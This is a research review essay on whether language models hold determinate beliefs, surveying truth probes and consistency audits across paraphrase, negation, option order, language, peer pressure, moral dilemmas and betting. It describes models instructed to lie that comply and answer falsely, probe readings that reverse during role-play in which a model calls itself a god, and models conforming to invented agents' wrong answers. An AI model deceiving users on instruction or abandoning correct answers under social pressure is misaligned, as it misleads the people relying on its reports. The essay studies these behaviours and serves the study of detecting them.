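### Truth, falsehood and neither

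The methods so far treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that such methods can't represent statements about which a model has no belief. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Each dataset contained true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model is likely to have learned anything about Staakess, so it should be classified as having no belief about that statement.

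Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the other two kinds. It reads all the tokens in a statement and searches for the informative ones, then combines the three probes' scores into probabilities. It worked better than ordinary true/false probes, including on datasets not used in training. Even when given a way to abstain when uncertain, the ordinary probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. As with CCS, a probe's confident output is therefore poor evidence that the model has a belief.

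Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. The "true" and "false" probes did not point in opposite directions, which they should if models represented truth and falsehood as exact opposites. The effective rank of the pair averaged 1.93, where 1 means the two directions lie on the same line and 2 means they are at right angles.

However, adding a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 3), where the second activation is high for unfamiliar names. Truth and falsehood are symmetrical here. If we build each probe by subtracting the average of the other two classes from the class it detects, the "true" probe is (1.5, −1.5) and the "false" probe is (−1.5, −1.5). These are at right angles because each probe points away from the unfamiliar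 names as well as from the opposite class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fitted their probes differently, but the third class would affect those too, so the angle does not show that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical.

The evidence for a third signal is firmer, because the probes could pick out "neither" statements in new datasets. It is less certain whether the signal marks the absence of a belief or only an unfamiliar name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for facts a model hasn't learned. Questions about real events after a model's training would be a better test, since the training data would include the names but not the answers.

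## Experiments that reword a statement or change its context

A fact that a model has learned may also appear in an unfamiliar form or context. For example, the statement that Tripoli is in Libya may contain typing errors, be in French, or follow a long conversation about something else. Several groups have tested probes on such inputs.

A change in a probe's output is updating if the new text gives a reason for it, and instability if it does not. For example, someone who believes that a shop is open should change their mind on seeing a "closed" sign, but not on seeing "open" misspelled. Only instability counts against a determinate belief. An output that stayed the same whatever the evidence would also be unlike a belief.

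### Training a new probe on the altered text

A probe trained on plain statements may fail on altered ones because of a flaw in the probe, as happened in several of the transfer experiments. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, therefore trained a new probe for each alteration and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. If the new probe also can't separate true statements from false ones, the information itself has become harder to read from the activations.

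They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from four families. Their texts were Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and three sets of questions with candidate answers: TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects). They altered these texts in five ways:

- one to five typing errors at random positions
- stray punctuation after every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
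- negation
- inverted word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each version, they compared a linear probe, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a method called P(True). P(True) prompts the model with a question about whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies, without using the activations.

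To measure how unfamiliar a text was, they used its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the text and P is the probability the model assigns to each. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and less probable tokens raise it. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, a model with public training data. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

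Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two probes and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true/false statements. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for P(True). On MMLU they were steeper, between −1.76 and −1.95. The paper calls these slopes "standardized", but a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1. The slopes are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

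The decline was also less general than Haller and colleagues suggest. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the neural network probe's slope was −0.07 on the true/false statements and +0.29 on MMLU, where the standard error was as large as the slope. A flat slope can mean that the model represents truth robustly, or that the probe had little accuracy to lose in the first place.

The decline is not explained by the models not knowing the answers. Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis on only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these questions but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 for the neural network, compared with −0.53 on the full set. (The earlier slope of −1.76 came from 11 selected subjects.) However, the model had answered the questions in their original wording, so its correct answers do not show that it could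 still understand the altered versions.

The result for negation is the clearest. When Haller and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on negated true/false statements, negation had no effect on the probes' AUROC. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on negated statements, so this result suggests that the fault was in the probes, as the weak-method reading predicts. It does not show that one direction works for both negated and unnegated statements, because a probe trained on negated statements can learn its own rule. A model could pass this test for every wording and still fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

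### Whether the alterations hide the meaning

A belief should not depend on spelling, but typing errors could cause a decline by making a claim hard to recognize, even if the model has a settled view of it. With punctuation after every five characters, "The earth orbits the sun" might become "The e,arth ;orbit.s the! sun". People can still read this, but the model receives unusual fragments of words and has to reconstruct the words from them. P(True) also declined, as one would expect if the model no longer recognized some of the statements.

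Random typing errors can also change a claim. One wrong digit makes "Columbus reached America in 1492" false, but the statement keeps its label "true", so a perfect belief detector's correct answer would be counted as an error. Five errors distort a short sentence much more than a long one, and many of the true/false statements are short.

The inverted sentences are better evidence of instability because they keep the words intact. AUROC on these sentences fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity, as it did for typing errors and punctuation. However, Haller and colleagues inverted the sentences automatically and did not test natural paraphrases, which they say are hard to generate reliably.

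Translation reduced AUROC more than the perplexity of the translated text would predict. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation of truth can break down even when the text remains fairly familiar. Machine-translation errors and the model's weaker knowledge in French and Spanish could each explain part of the drop. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. If the model splits French words into more tokens, the later tokens in each word may be easy to predict, which would lower perplexity without making the text more familiar.

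The choice of layer may also matter. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model might need several more layers to process garbled or inverted text, in which case a probe at a later layer would do better. Their results show that unfamiliar wording makes truth harder to detect at a fixed layer, but not that the model has lost the belief or would judge any particular claim differently.

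### Premises that should and should not matter

Schouten and colleagues test updating directly by putting other sentences before the one they probe. One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions. One prompt begins with the question of whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. Next come two premises labeled as correct, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there, and the prompt ends with a judgment of one of the answers. The other dataset, SNLI, has descriptions of pictures that the model isn't shown, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by statements such as "The children are wet".

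The table gives the average output of linear probes on Llama2-7b for statements that follow from the premises. Schouten and colleagues trained some of the probes on prompts without premises and others on prompts that described the premises as correct.

| Dataset and training | No premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
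| EntailmentBank, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| SNLI, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SNLI, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Supporting premises raised the output in every row, and contradicting premises lowered it. In the first row, for instance, the output for contradicted statements fell to 0.24. The output updated on the premises even when the probe's training data contained none.

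But the probes also responded to nonsense. Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of each premise with random ones, or swapped the premise for an unrelated one, and calculated

error = |p(after the altered premise) − p(alone)| / |p(after the real premise) − p(alone)|

If the real premise moves the output from 0.5 to 0.8 and a string of random letters moves it to 0.2, the error is 1. On EntailmentBank, the probe trained without premises was unstable. Its average error was 1.04 for random letters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, so irrelevant text moved its output about as far as evidence did. For the probe trained with premises, the errors were 0.52 and 0.58. Both probes used the same model, so much of the instability came from the probe, which fits the weak-method reading. The rest could come from the probe or the model.

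Results for premises labeled incorrect are harder to interpret, because a model could reasonably respond in two ways. If it accepts the label, it should stop treating the premise as support. But it can also rely on its own knowledge and ignore the label, since New York is in the northern hemisphere. The EntailmentBank outputs of 0.59 and 0.60 lie between these two responses.

On SNLI the model cannot give the second response, because it has no knowledge of the picture. Telling the model that a description is wrong should remove most of the support for whatever follows from it, yet the output was still 0.81 in the last row, which is a failure to update. The probe may be responding to the shared subject matter of the two sentences as well as to the logical relation between them. In the third row, the incorrect premise raised the output more than the correct one. Schouten and colleagues suspect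 a known flaw in SNLI, which is that one can often guess the right label from the second sentence alone.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to change how it treats premises. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the probes' outputs depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

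They also tested whether the model uses these directions when it draws inferences. In Llama2-13b, they shifted the activations over a premise towards "false" and read the probe's output for the next statement. The output fell by up to about ten percentage points for statements that the premise supported, and rose for those it contradicted. The direction therefore has some effect on how the model relates one claim to another, as we would expect if it were part of a belief.

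### Instructions to lie

A request to lie gives no evidence about the world, so it should change what a model says but not what it believes. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements correctly, to judge them incorrectly, or simply to judge them. When told to judge incorrectly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Not every model complied, and Mistral-7B was still correct 92% of the time.

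Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the type of probe developed by Bürger and colleagues reached 80% to 86% at the best layer for each instruction. Long and colleagues conclude that a single boundary in the middle layers works for all three instructions, and that the model keeps its factual information and reverses the answer later.

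Their experiment can't establish this, because they trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the instruction to deceive, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe that predicts one gives a probe that predicts the other. Jayabahu's game had the same ambiguity when it included only allies. Training a probe under the truthful instruction and testing it under the deceptive one would resolve the ambiguity.

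Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a few features from a large learned set. They averaged these features over each dataset and compared the averages between instructions. The deceptive instruction changed the averages sharply, especially around layers 10 to 16 of Llama, whereas the truthful and neutral instructions gave similar results. But if half the statements are true and half false, a model that swapped its representations of true and false statements would have the same average. The shift shows that the model's activations reflect the instruction to deceive, but it is not evidence that the model's beliefs about the statements have changed.

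### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed probe readings from one exchange to the next, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They put each yes/no question to the model with both answers and recorded the activations over "Yes" or "No". They then calculated a margin:

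margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before squashing and the sum runs over the questions. The margin is positive when the probe favours the right answers overall, and negative when it favours the wrong ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first trained a probe on ordinary questions with no preceding conversation. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and two examples of reversed answers followed, the margin became negative on new science questions. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that fit the context. They therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, to favour the factual answer in both cases.

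This better probe still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but roughly unchanged for general science questions. If the probe had merely stopped working on long texts, it should have failed on both kinds of question. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78% to 0%.

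CCS was less reliable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general questions without a conversation. After a conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general questions. Part of the change seen with CCS therefore comes from the method's ordinary instability.

### Evidence, or a change of role

The chakra conversation contains no good evidence that chakras have spiritual power, so if the probe measures the model's own belief, the reversal shows that the belief is unstable. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the reversal as role-playing, with the model's representations adapting to fit the role. The probe would then be measuring one character's view before the conversation and another's after it, and neither character's view need have changed. This is close to the relative-belief reading, although Lampinen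 and colleagues avoid calling the changes beliefs.

Several of their results fit this explanation. Replaying a conversation that Gemma had not written had much the same effect as having a conversation with Gemma. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Both sides' earlier arguments were still in the text, so a reader weighing them would be unlikely to change views at every turn.

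Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. The readings barely changed after a story about a civilization inside the Sun, and changed only somewhat after one about a language model becoming conscious. In both cases the model had supposedly written the story but had not taken part in it. However, a story also signals that its claims are not meant as fact, so the stories removed testimony as well as the model's role, and testimony can be a reason to update. Schouten and colleagues' design depends on this, since the probe is supposed to take into account premises that are simply asserted.

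The same difficulty affects an exchange that Lampinen and colleagues added to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation and the model criticized its earlier replies. The readings then moved considerably back towards the right answers but did not fully recover. The criticism may have been evidence that the earlier claims were wrong, or it may have put the model in the role of a critic. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the questions may itself alter the role. Poulis and colleagues found that even a plain request for a judgement changed the truth directions.

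Researchers could run a conversation in which only the user makes the claims about chakras and the model does not agree with them. This would help to show whether the probe's readings reversed because of the user's claims or because of the role the model was playing. Rewording the questions at the end of the original conversation would test the relative-belief interpretation more directly. If the model represents a character with settled views, the probe's readings should stay reversed under any wording of the questions.

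## Audits of models' answers to the same question in different words

Most of the experiments so far require a model's activations, which companies seldom release for their strongest models. Researchers can audit a model without them by asking it the same question in several ways and checking whether its answers agree. These audits also test the no-belief reading's prediction that a model's answers should be unstable where probe readings are unstable.

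### How to score consistency

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) scores consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Suppose a model completes four versions of a sentence about which network first showed the series *Homeland*, answering Showtime three times and NBC once. Three of the six possible pairs have matching answers, so the score is 50%, even though three of the four answers are the same. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that answered NBC all four times would get 100%.

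Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer, using BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, small models of the time that fill in a missing word. Average consistency was between 49.8% and 61.1%, even though the models could choose only from a list of suitable answers. BERT-large completed 48.1% of the facts correctly in one standard wording, but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but 23% accurate, which is one reason the consistency of different models is hard to compare.

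### Separating wording from chance

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so they can give different answers to the same question even when the wording is identical. Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, regardless of wording. Two of its answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so 32% of pairs conflict even though the wording has no effect.

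Researchers can correct for this by asking each wording repeatedly. If the model says "yes" with probability p to one wording and q to another, then

(average agreement within each wording) − (agreement between wordings) = (p − q)²

Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers with probability p = 1 under the first wording and q = 0.6 under the second. Two responses to the first wording then always agree, and two responses to the second agree with probability 0.52, for an average of 0.76. Responses to different wordings agree with probability 0.60, so the change of wording accounts for a drop of 0.16. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made this kind of comparison for open-ended requests, collecting 20 responses to each prompt from 42 models. The average similarity of responses was 0.821 within one wording and 0.781 across paraphrases, so most of the variation occurred even when the wording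 stayed the same.

Many audits instead use deterministic decoding (temperature 0), in which the model always takes the most probable token. This removes randomness but can exaggerate small effects. If rewording a question lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the answer changes from "yes" to "no", although the measure above would be only 0.0004. An answer that flips under deterministic decoding may therefore come from a model that was close to undecided under both wordings.

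Rewording a question can have a large effect on a model's answers without changing its beliefs. The answers also depend on how the model interprets the question, what format the instructions require, and the model's tendency to agree with the person asking.

### Paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of the recent paraphrase audits, tested 13 models on factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then had GPT-4.1-mini and a second model check that the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed that it was for 92–98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs. All models answered with deterministic decoding.

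Faghih and colleagues marked factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and mathematical answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of questions for which a model's answers to different wordings were not all marked the same.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
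| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 30% | 28% | 32% |

Most of the variation across wordings did not show up in overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was right about 38.3% of the original questions, and taking its most common result across wordings gave 38.4%. The most common result differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

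These figures compare the marks given to answers, so they only roughly count contradictions. A model that names a city in reply to one wording and says it doesn't know in reply to another gets two different marks, though it hasn't contradicted itself. Two different wrong answers get the same mark. Llama 3.1 8B looks very stable on SimpleQA mainly because it declined to answer, and in a related test it attempted fewer than 5% of the questions. In mathematics, a changed answer may only mean that the model made a mistake in one step of the working.

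Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one rewording correctly after getting the original wrong. They take this as a sign that the knowledge is present but hard to retrieve, which would support the weak-method reading. But guessing can produce the same pattern. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing right each time, its chance of at least one right answer to six wordings is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. When they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering, its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its incorrect answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the change was mostly that it answered more often.

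*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their reported sensitivity to wording to rigid scoring, which can reject a right answer because it uses a synonym. Using a language model as the judge greatly reduced the variation. This result is compatible with Faghih and colleagues' audit, because it concerns benchmark scores, which hardly changed in that audit either. Some models are also far more consistent than others. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered rephrased versions of a question almost entirely "yes" or almost entirely "no", while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split.

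### Negation

When a claim is negated, a coherent model's answer should switch between "true" and "false". *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) requires "unknown" to stay "unknown". Audits that allow "unknown" need to interpret it carefully, because the answer may mean either that the premises don't settle the claim or only that the model can't tell.

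Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested negation with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city but Madrid is an acceptable answer. They built about 105,000 examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. Among the questions each model had originally answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer to the negated version in 60.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%. In the rest, the models repeated their original answer, which the negated question excluded.

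If a model answers "Madrid" to both the question and its negation, its answers taken literally imply that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that it isn't. But in the six open models, this happened more often when the model was more confident of its original answer. We would expect the opposite if the cause were the lack of a settled belief. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of these models and found that negation works by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as Paris. When the original answer has strong support, the suppression can be too weak to overcome it. The resulting error is a failure to process the question, and is little evidence of what the model takes to be true of Madrid. A model might also treat the negated question as a typing mistake because it is so odd.

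### The order of the options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question does not change its wording. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, decoding at temperature 0. They rotated the options so that each appeared in every position, and counted a flip if the model did not choose the same option every time. A model that guessed at random would flip on 98% of four-option questions.

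| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flips | ARC accuracy | ARC flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% | 95% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% | 96% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 31% | 89% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 55% | 77% | 30% |

The test's design may have caused a few of the flips. Seventy-eight of the MMLU questions had an option such as "all of the above", which makes little sense at the top of a list. But these were only 7% of the questions, so they can't explain most of the flips.

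The multiple-choice format accounts for some of the other flips. When GPT-4.1 mini first answered MMLU questions in its own words, without seeing the options, and then matched its answer to one of them, its flip rate fell by about 8 percentage points while its accuracy hardly changed. The flips that remained could come from questions on which the model has no belief and chooses an option by its position. The lower flip rates on ARC, where the models answer more questions correctly, fit this explanation. An audit may therefore find that a model has firm beliefs about some questions in a subject and no determinate belief about others.

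### The language of the question

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel's patterns into 45 languages and found that consistency was much worse outside English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly sampled factual answers from four newer open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and compared the distributions of answers instead of single replies. It found the models "systematically unstable" across languages.

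Political questions make the comparison harder to interpret. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Each model read the official voter information in each of four languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh) and had to answer "yes" or "no" in the same language, again at temperature 0. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%.

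Even Mistral's 50% may overstate how settled its views are. In German, with the shortest version of the information, it voted "no" on 40 of the 48 proposals. A model that voted "no" at random with that probability in every language would give the same vote in all four about 48% of the time (0.833⁴ + 0.167⁴). Mistral's consistency could therefore come almost entirely from a general tendency to vote "no", whatever the proposal.

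Another possible explanation for GPT-5.4's consistency is that it learned the referendum results during training. Its votes in German matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referendums, including nearly all the close ones. A model that remembered the results would vote the same way in every language, even if it had no opinion about the proposals. The match could also mean that GPT-5.4 formed stable political judgements that happen to agree with those of Swiss voters.

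A model might also have different beliefs in different languages, which is a version of the relative-belief reading. If so, its answers should stay the same across paraphrases within German and change only when the question is in French. Barmettler used the official texts without paraphrases, so his results cannot distinguish this possibility from general instability or from a poor grasp of Romansh, which has only about 60,000 regular speakers.

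### Confident answers that collapse under pressure

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can overstate how firmly it holds a belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 random samples. They then asked the questions again after a dialogue in which several invented AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, without the dialogue, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents gave that answer.

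Xu and colleagues argue that a robust belief should come with knowledge of related facts. For each of 2,000 facts they wrote about eight neighbouring questions, for instance about the person's profession or the consequences of the fact, and calculated

S = f₀ × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

where f₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and f₁ to fₘ are its success rates on the m neighbours. If f₀ is 1 and three neighbours score 1, 0.9 and 0.3, then S = 0.27^(1/3) ≈ 0.65. Repeated sampling of the main question alone would give a perfect 1.

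They tested this score on four models, using only facts that each model had answered correctly every time. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 23–29% on roughly the lowest-scoring third of facts and by 11–19% on the highest-scoring third. Neighbours therefore help predict which answers a model will keep under pressure. But the high-scoring facts were also better known and easier, so the score may partly measure how often a fact appeared in the training data. The size of the drop is also uncertain. In the main experiments, when all its peers gave the same wrong answer, the same Qwen3 model was still right 62% of the time on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones.

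Xu and colleagues describe such interference as "mild", but agreement among several independent witnesses is normally good evidence, and the model had no way to detect that these witnesses were invented. Its change of answer could be reasonable updating, or it could be conformity, as when people in Asch's experiments gave answers they could see were wrong because everyone else had. Asking the model to reconsider recovered many of the right answers. For Qwen3's low-scoring facts, accuracy then fell by 16.0% instead of 28.8%. The model apparently still had the information, so its change of answer is weaker evidence that it lacked a belief.

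### Moral dilemmas

A model may have no settled view on moral and political questions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) cites studies in which political positions changed with paraphrasing, answer format, the order of labels and the character the model was playing. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to measure how much of this change comes from the form of the answer. He put 20 established dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing someone to save others, to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million separate trials.

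In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the chance that the model favours the greater good when "yes" is the answer that does so, and p₋ the chance when "no" is. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and pull of the answer = p₊ − p₋

A model that always favours the greater good has a stance of 1 and a pull of 0, while one that answers "no" to everything has a stance of 0 and a pull of −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off and "yes" printed first, had an average pull of −0.91, so it mostly said that it neither approved nor opposed. Huang reversed the printed order and attributed −0.70 of this pull to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position. He cautions that some of the data planned for this estimate were unusable.

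A small pull in one test doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are free of such effects. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a pull of only −0.08 in the yes/no test with reasoning off, so an audit that only reversed the question would have rated it among the most consistent models. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, and varied which label meant what, the model showed a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whether the question was about approving or opposing.

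Huang then removed the forced choice. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was, on several scales and in several wordings. In a separate test, they said in their own words what they would do, and two models from different companies classified the replies. Of about 23,000 free replies, 97.5% took a clear side, and the two classifiers never put the same reply on opposite sides. For the typical model, the free replies and the ratings correlated at 0.87 across the dilemmas. So a model that contradicts itself in yes/no answers can still have a fairly stable pattern of moral responses, as we would expect if the weak-method reading is right.

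However, a high correlation shows mainly that the two methods order the dilemmas similarly. The methods can still disagree about dilemmas that are evenly balanced for the model, where the form of the question had the most effect. The model may have no determinate view on these. Huang also notes that the dilemmas may have appeared in the models' training data. If so, a stable response could be a learned one that would not extend to unfamiliar cases.

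Training can also make answers more consistent without making the judgement behind them more stable. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself changed its verdict in 6.6% of highly ambiguous cases when the options swapped places, compared with 14.3% before training. But it still sided with whichever party to a conflict was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).

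## Tests of whether one degree of belief explains many answers

Even if a model answers a question the same way in every wording, the answer might be unrelated to anything else the model does. Beliefs normally link answers to different questions. Someone who thinks it will probably rain should give dry weather a low probability and accept a bet on rain at good odds. Several groups have looked for such links by asking models for probabilities and decisions about the same uncertain event.

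### Probabilities that do not add up

In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of weather and political events in 2025. They used 24 pairs of events and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models broke these rules in much the same pattern as people do, and the larger models deviated less.

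Zhu and Griffiths favour a theory that explains how coherent probabilities could produce incoherent answers. A judge starts from a coherent probability but reports a number closer to 0.5. Suppose that the three underlying probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and that each report is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. The reports are then 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the sum is 0.1 instead of 0. However, a model that answered 0.5 to every question would also get a positive sum without having estimated anything, so we cannot tell from the sums alone whether there is a coherent estimate behind the answers.

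More recent models still have this problem when each question is asked in a new conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the alternatives must sum to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but a model can fit its later answers to the earlier ones in the same dialogue. Coherence within a dialogue is therefore weaker evidence of a settled belief than agreement between separate conversations would be.

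When evidence arrives, probabilities should also change by the amount Bayes' rule gives. If a disease has a probability of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. A symptom twice as common among people with the disease as among those without it doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates departed from this rule when the evidence was presented in several ways. With some presentations the updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often led to better results on the task than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. If a model overestimates how strongly a symptom points to a disease, for example, applying Bayes' rule exactly will carry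 the error into the diagnosis. A departure from the rule may therefore mean that the model's stated probabilities leave out something that its final judgement takes into account.

### Bets that go against stated probabilities

Suppose that a model gives an event a probability of 60% but refuses a bet that pays 2 points if the event happens and costs 1 point if it doesn't. With probability p, the expected gain is

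2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. At 60% the bet is worth 0.8 points on average, so refusing it seems to contradict the stated probability.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models for contradictions of this kind. They first checked whether the models understood betting, using a market that put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 25% or 75%. Six of the seven always bet on the right side, but Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of its four bets.

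The main test used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues asked each model for its probability, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time.

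A sensible forecaster might treat the market's probability as evidence. This can explain smaller bets, or indifference if the forecaster adopts the market's view completely, but not a consistent preference for the wrong side. A forecaster who starts at 80%, sees a market at 50% and moves to 65% should still bet on "yes". Each model also bet in much the same directions whether its goal was to maximize its money or the logarithm of its money, with a correlation of around 90%. So something stable influenced the bets, perhaps a rule of thumb such as backing the market's favourite, but the probabilities that Pal and colleagues had measured did not capture it.

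Two further tests did not depend on any particular threshold for acting. In one, the models had a reliable search tool for trivia questions, to use only when unsure. In the other, the models were told that an answer was wrong, and the test recorded whether they changed it. A consistent model should search less and defend its answer more often as its confidence rises. Most correlations were positive but moderate. The correlation with tool use was about zero for Mistral's stated confidence and for the confidence calculated from Llama's token probabilities.

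Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task accuracy. Both figures are rough because they come from just seven models.

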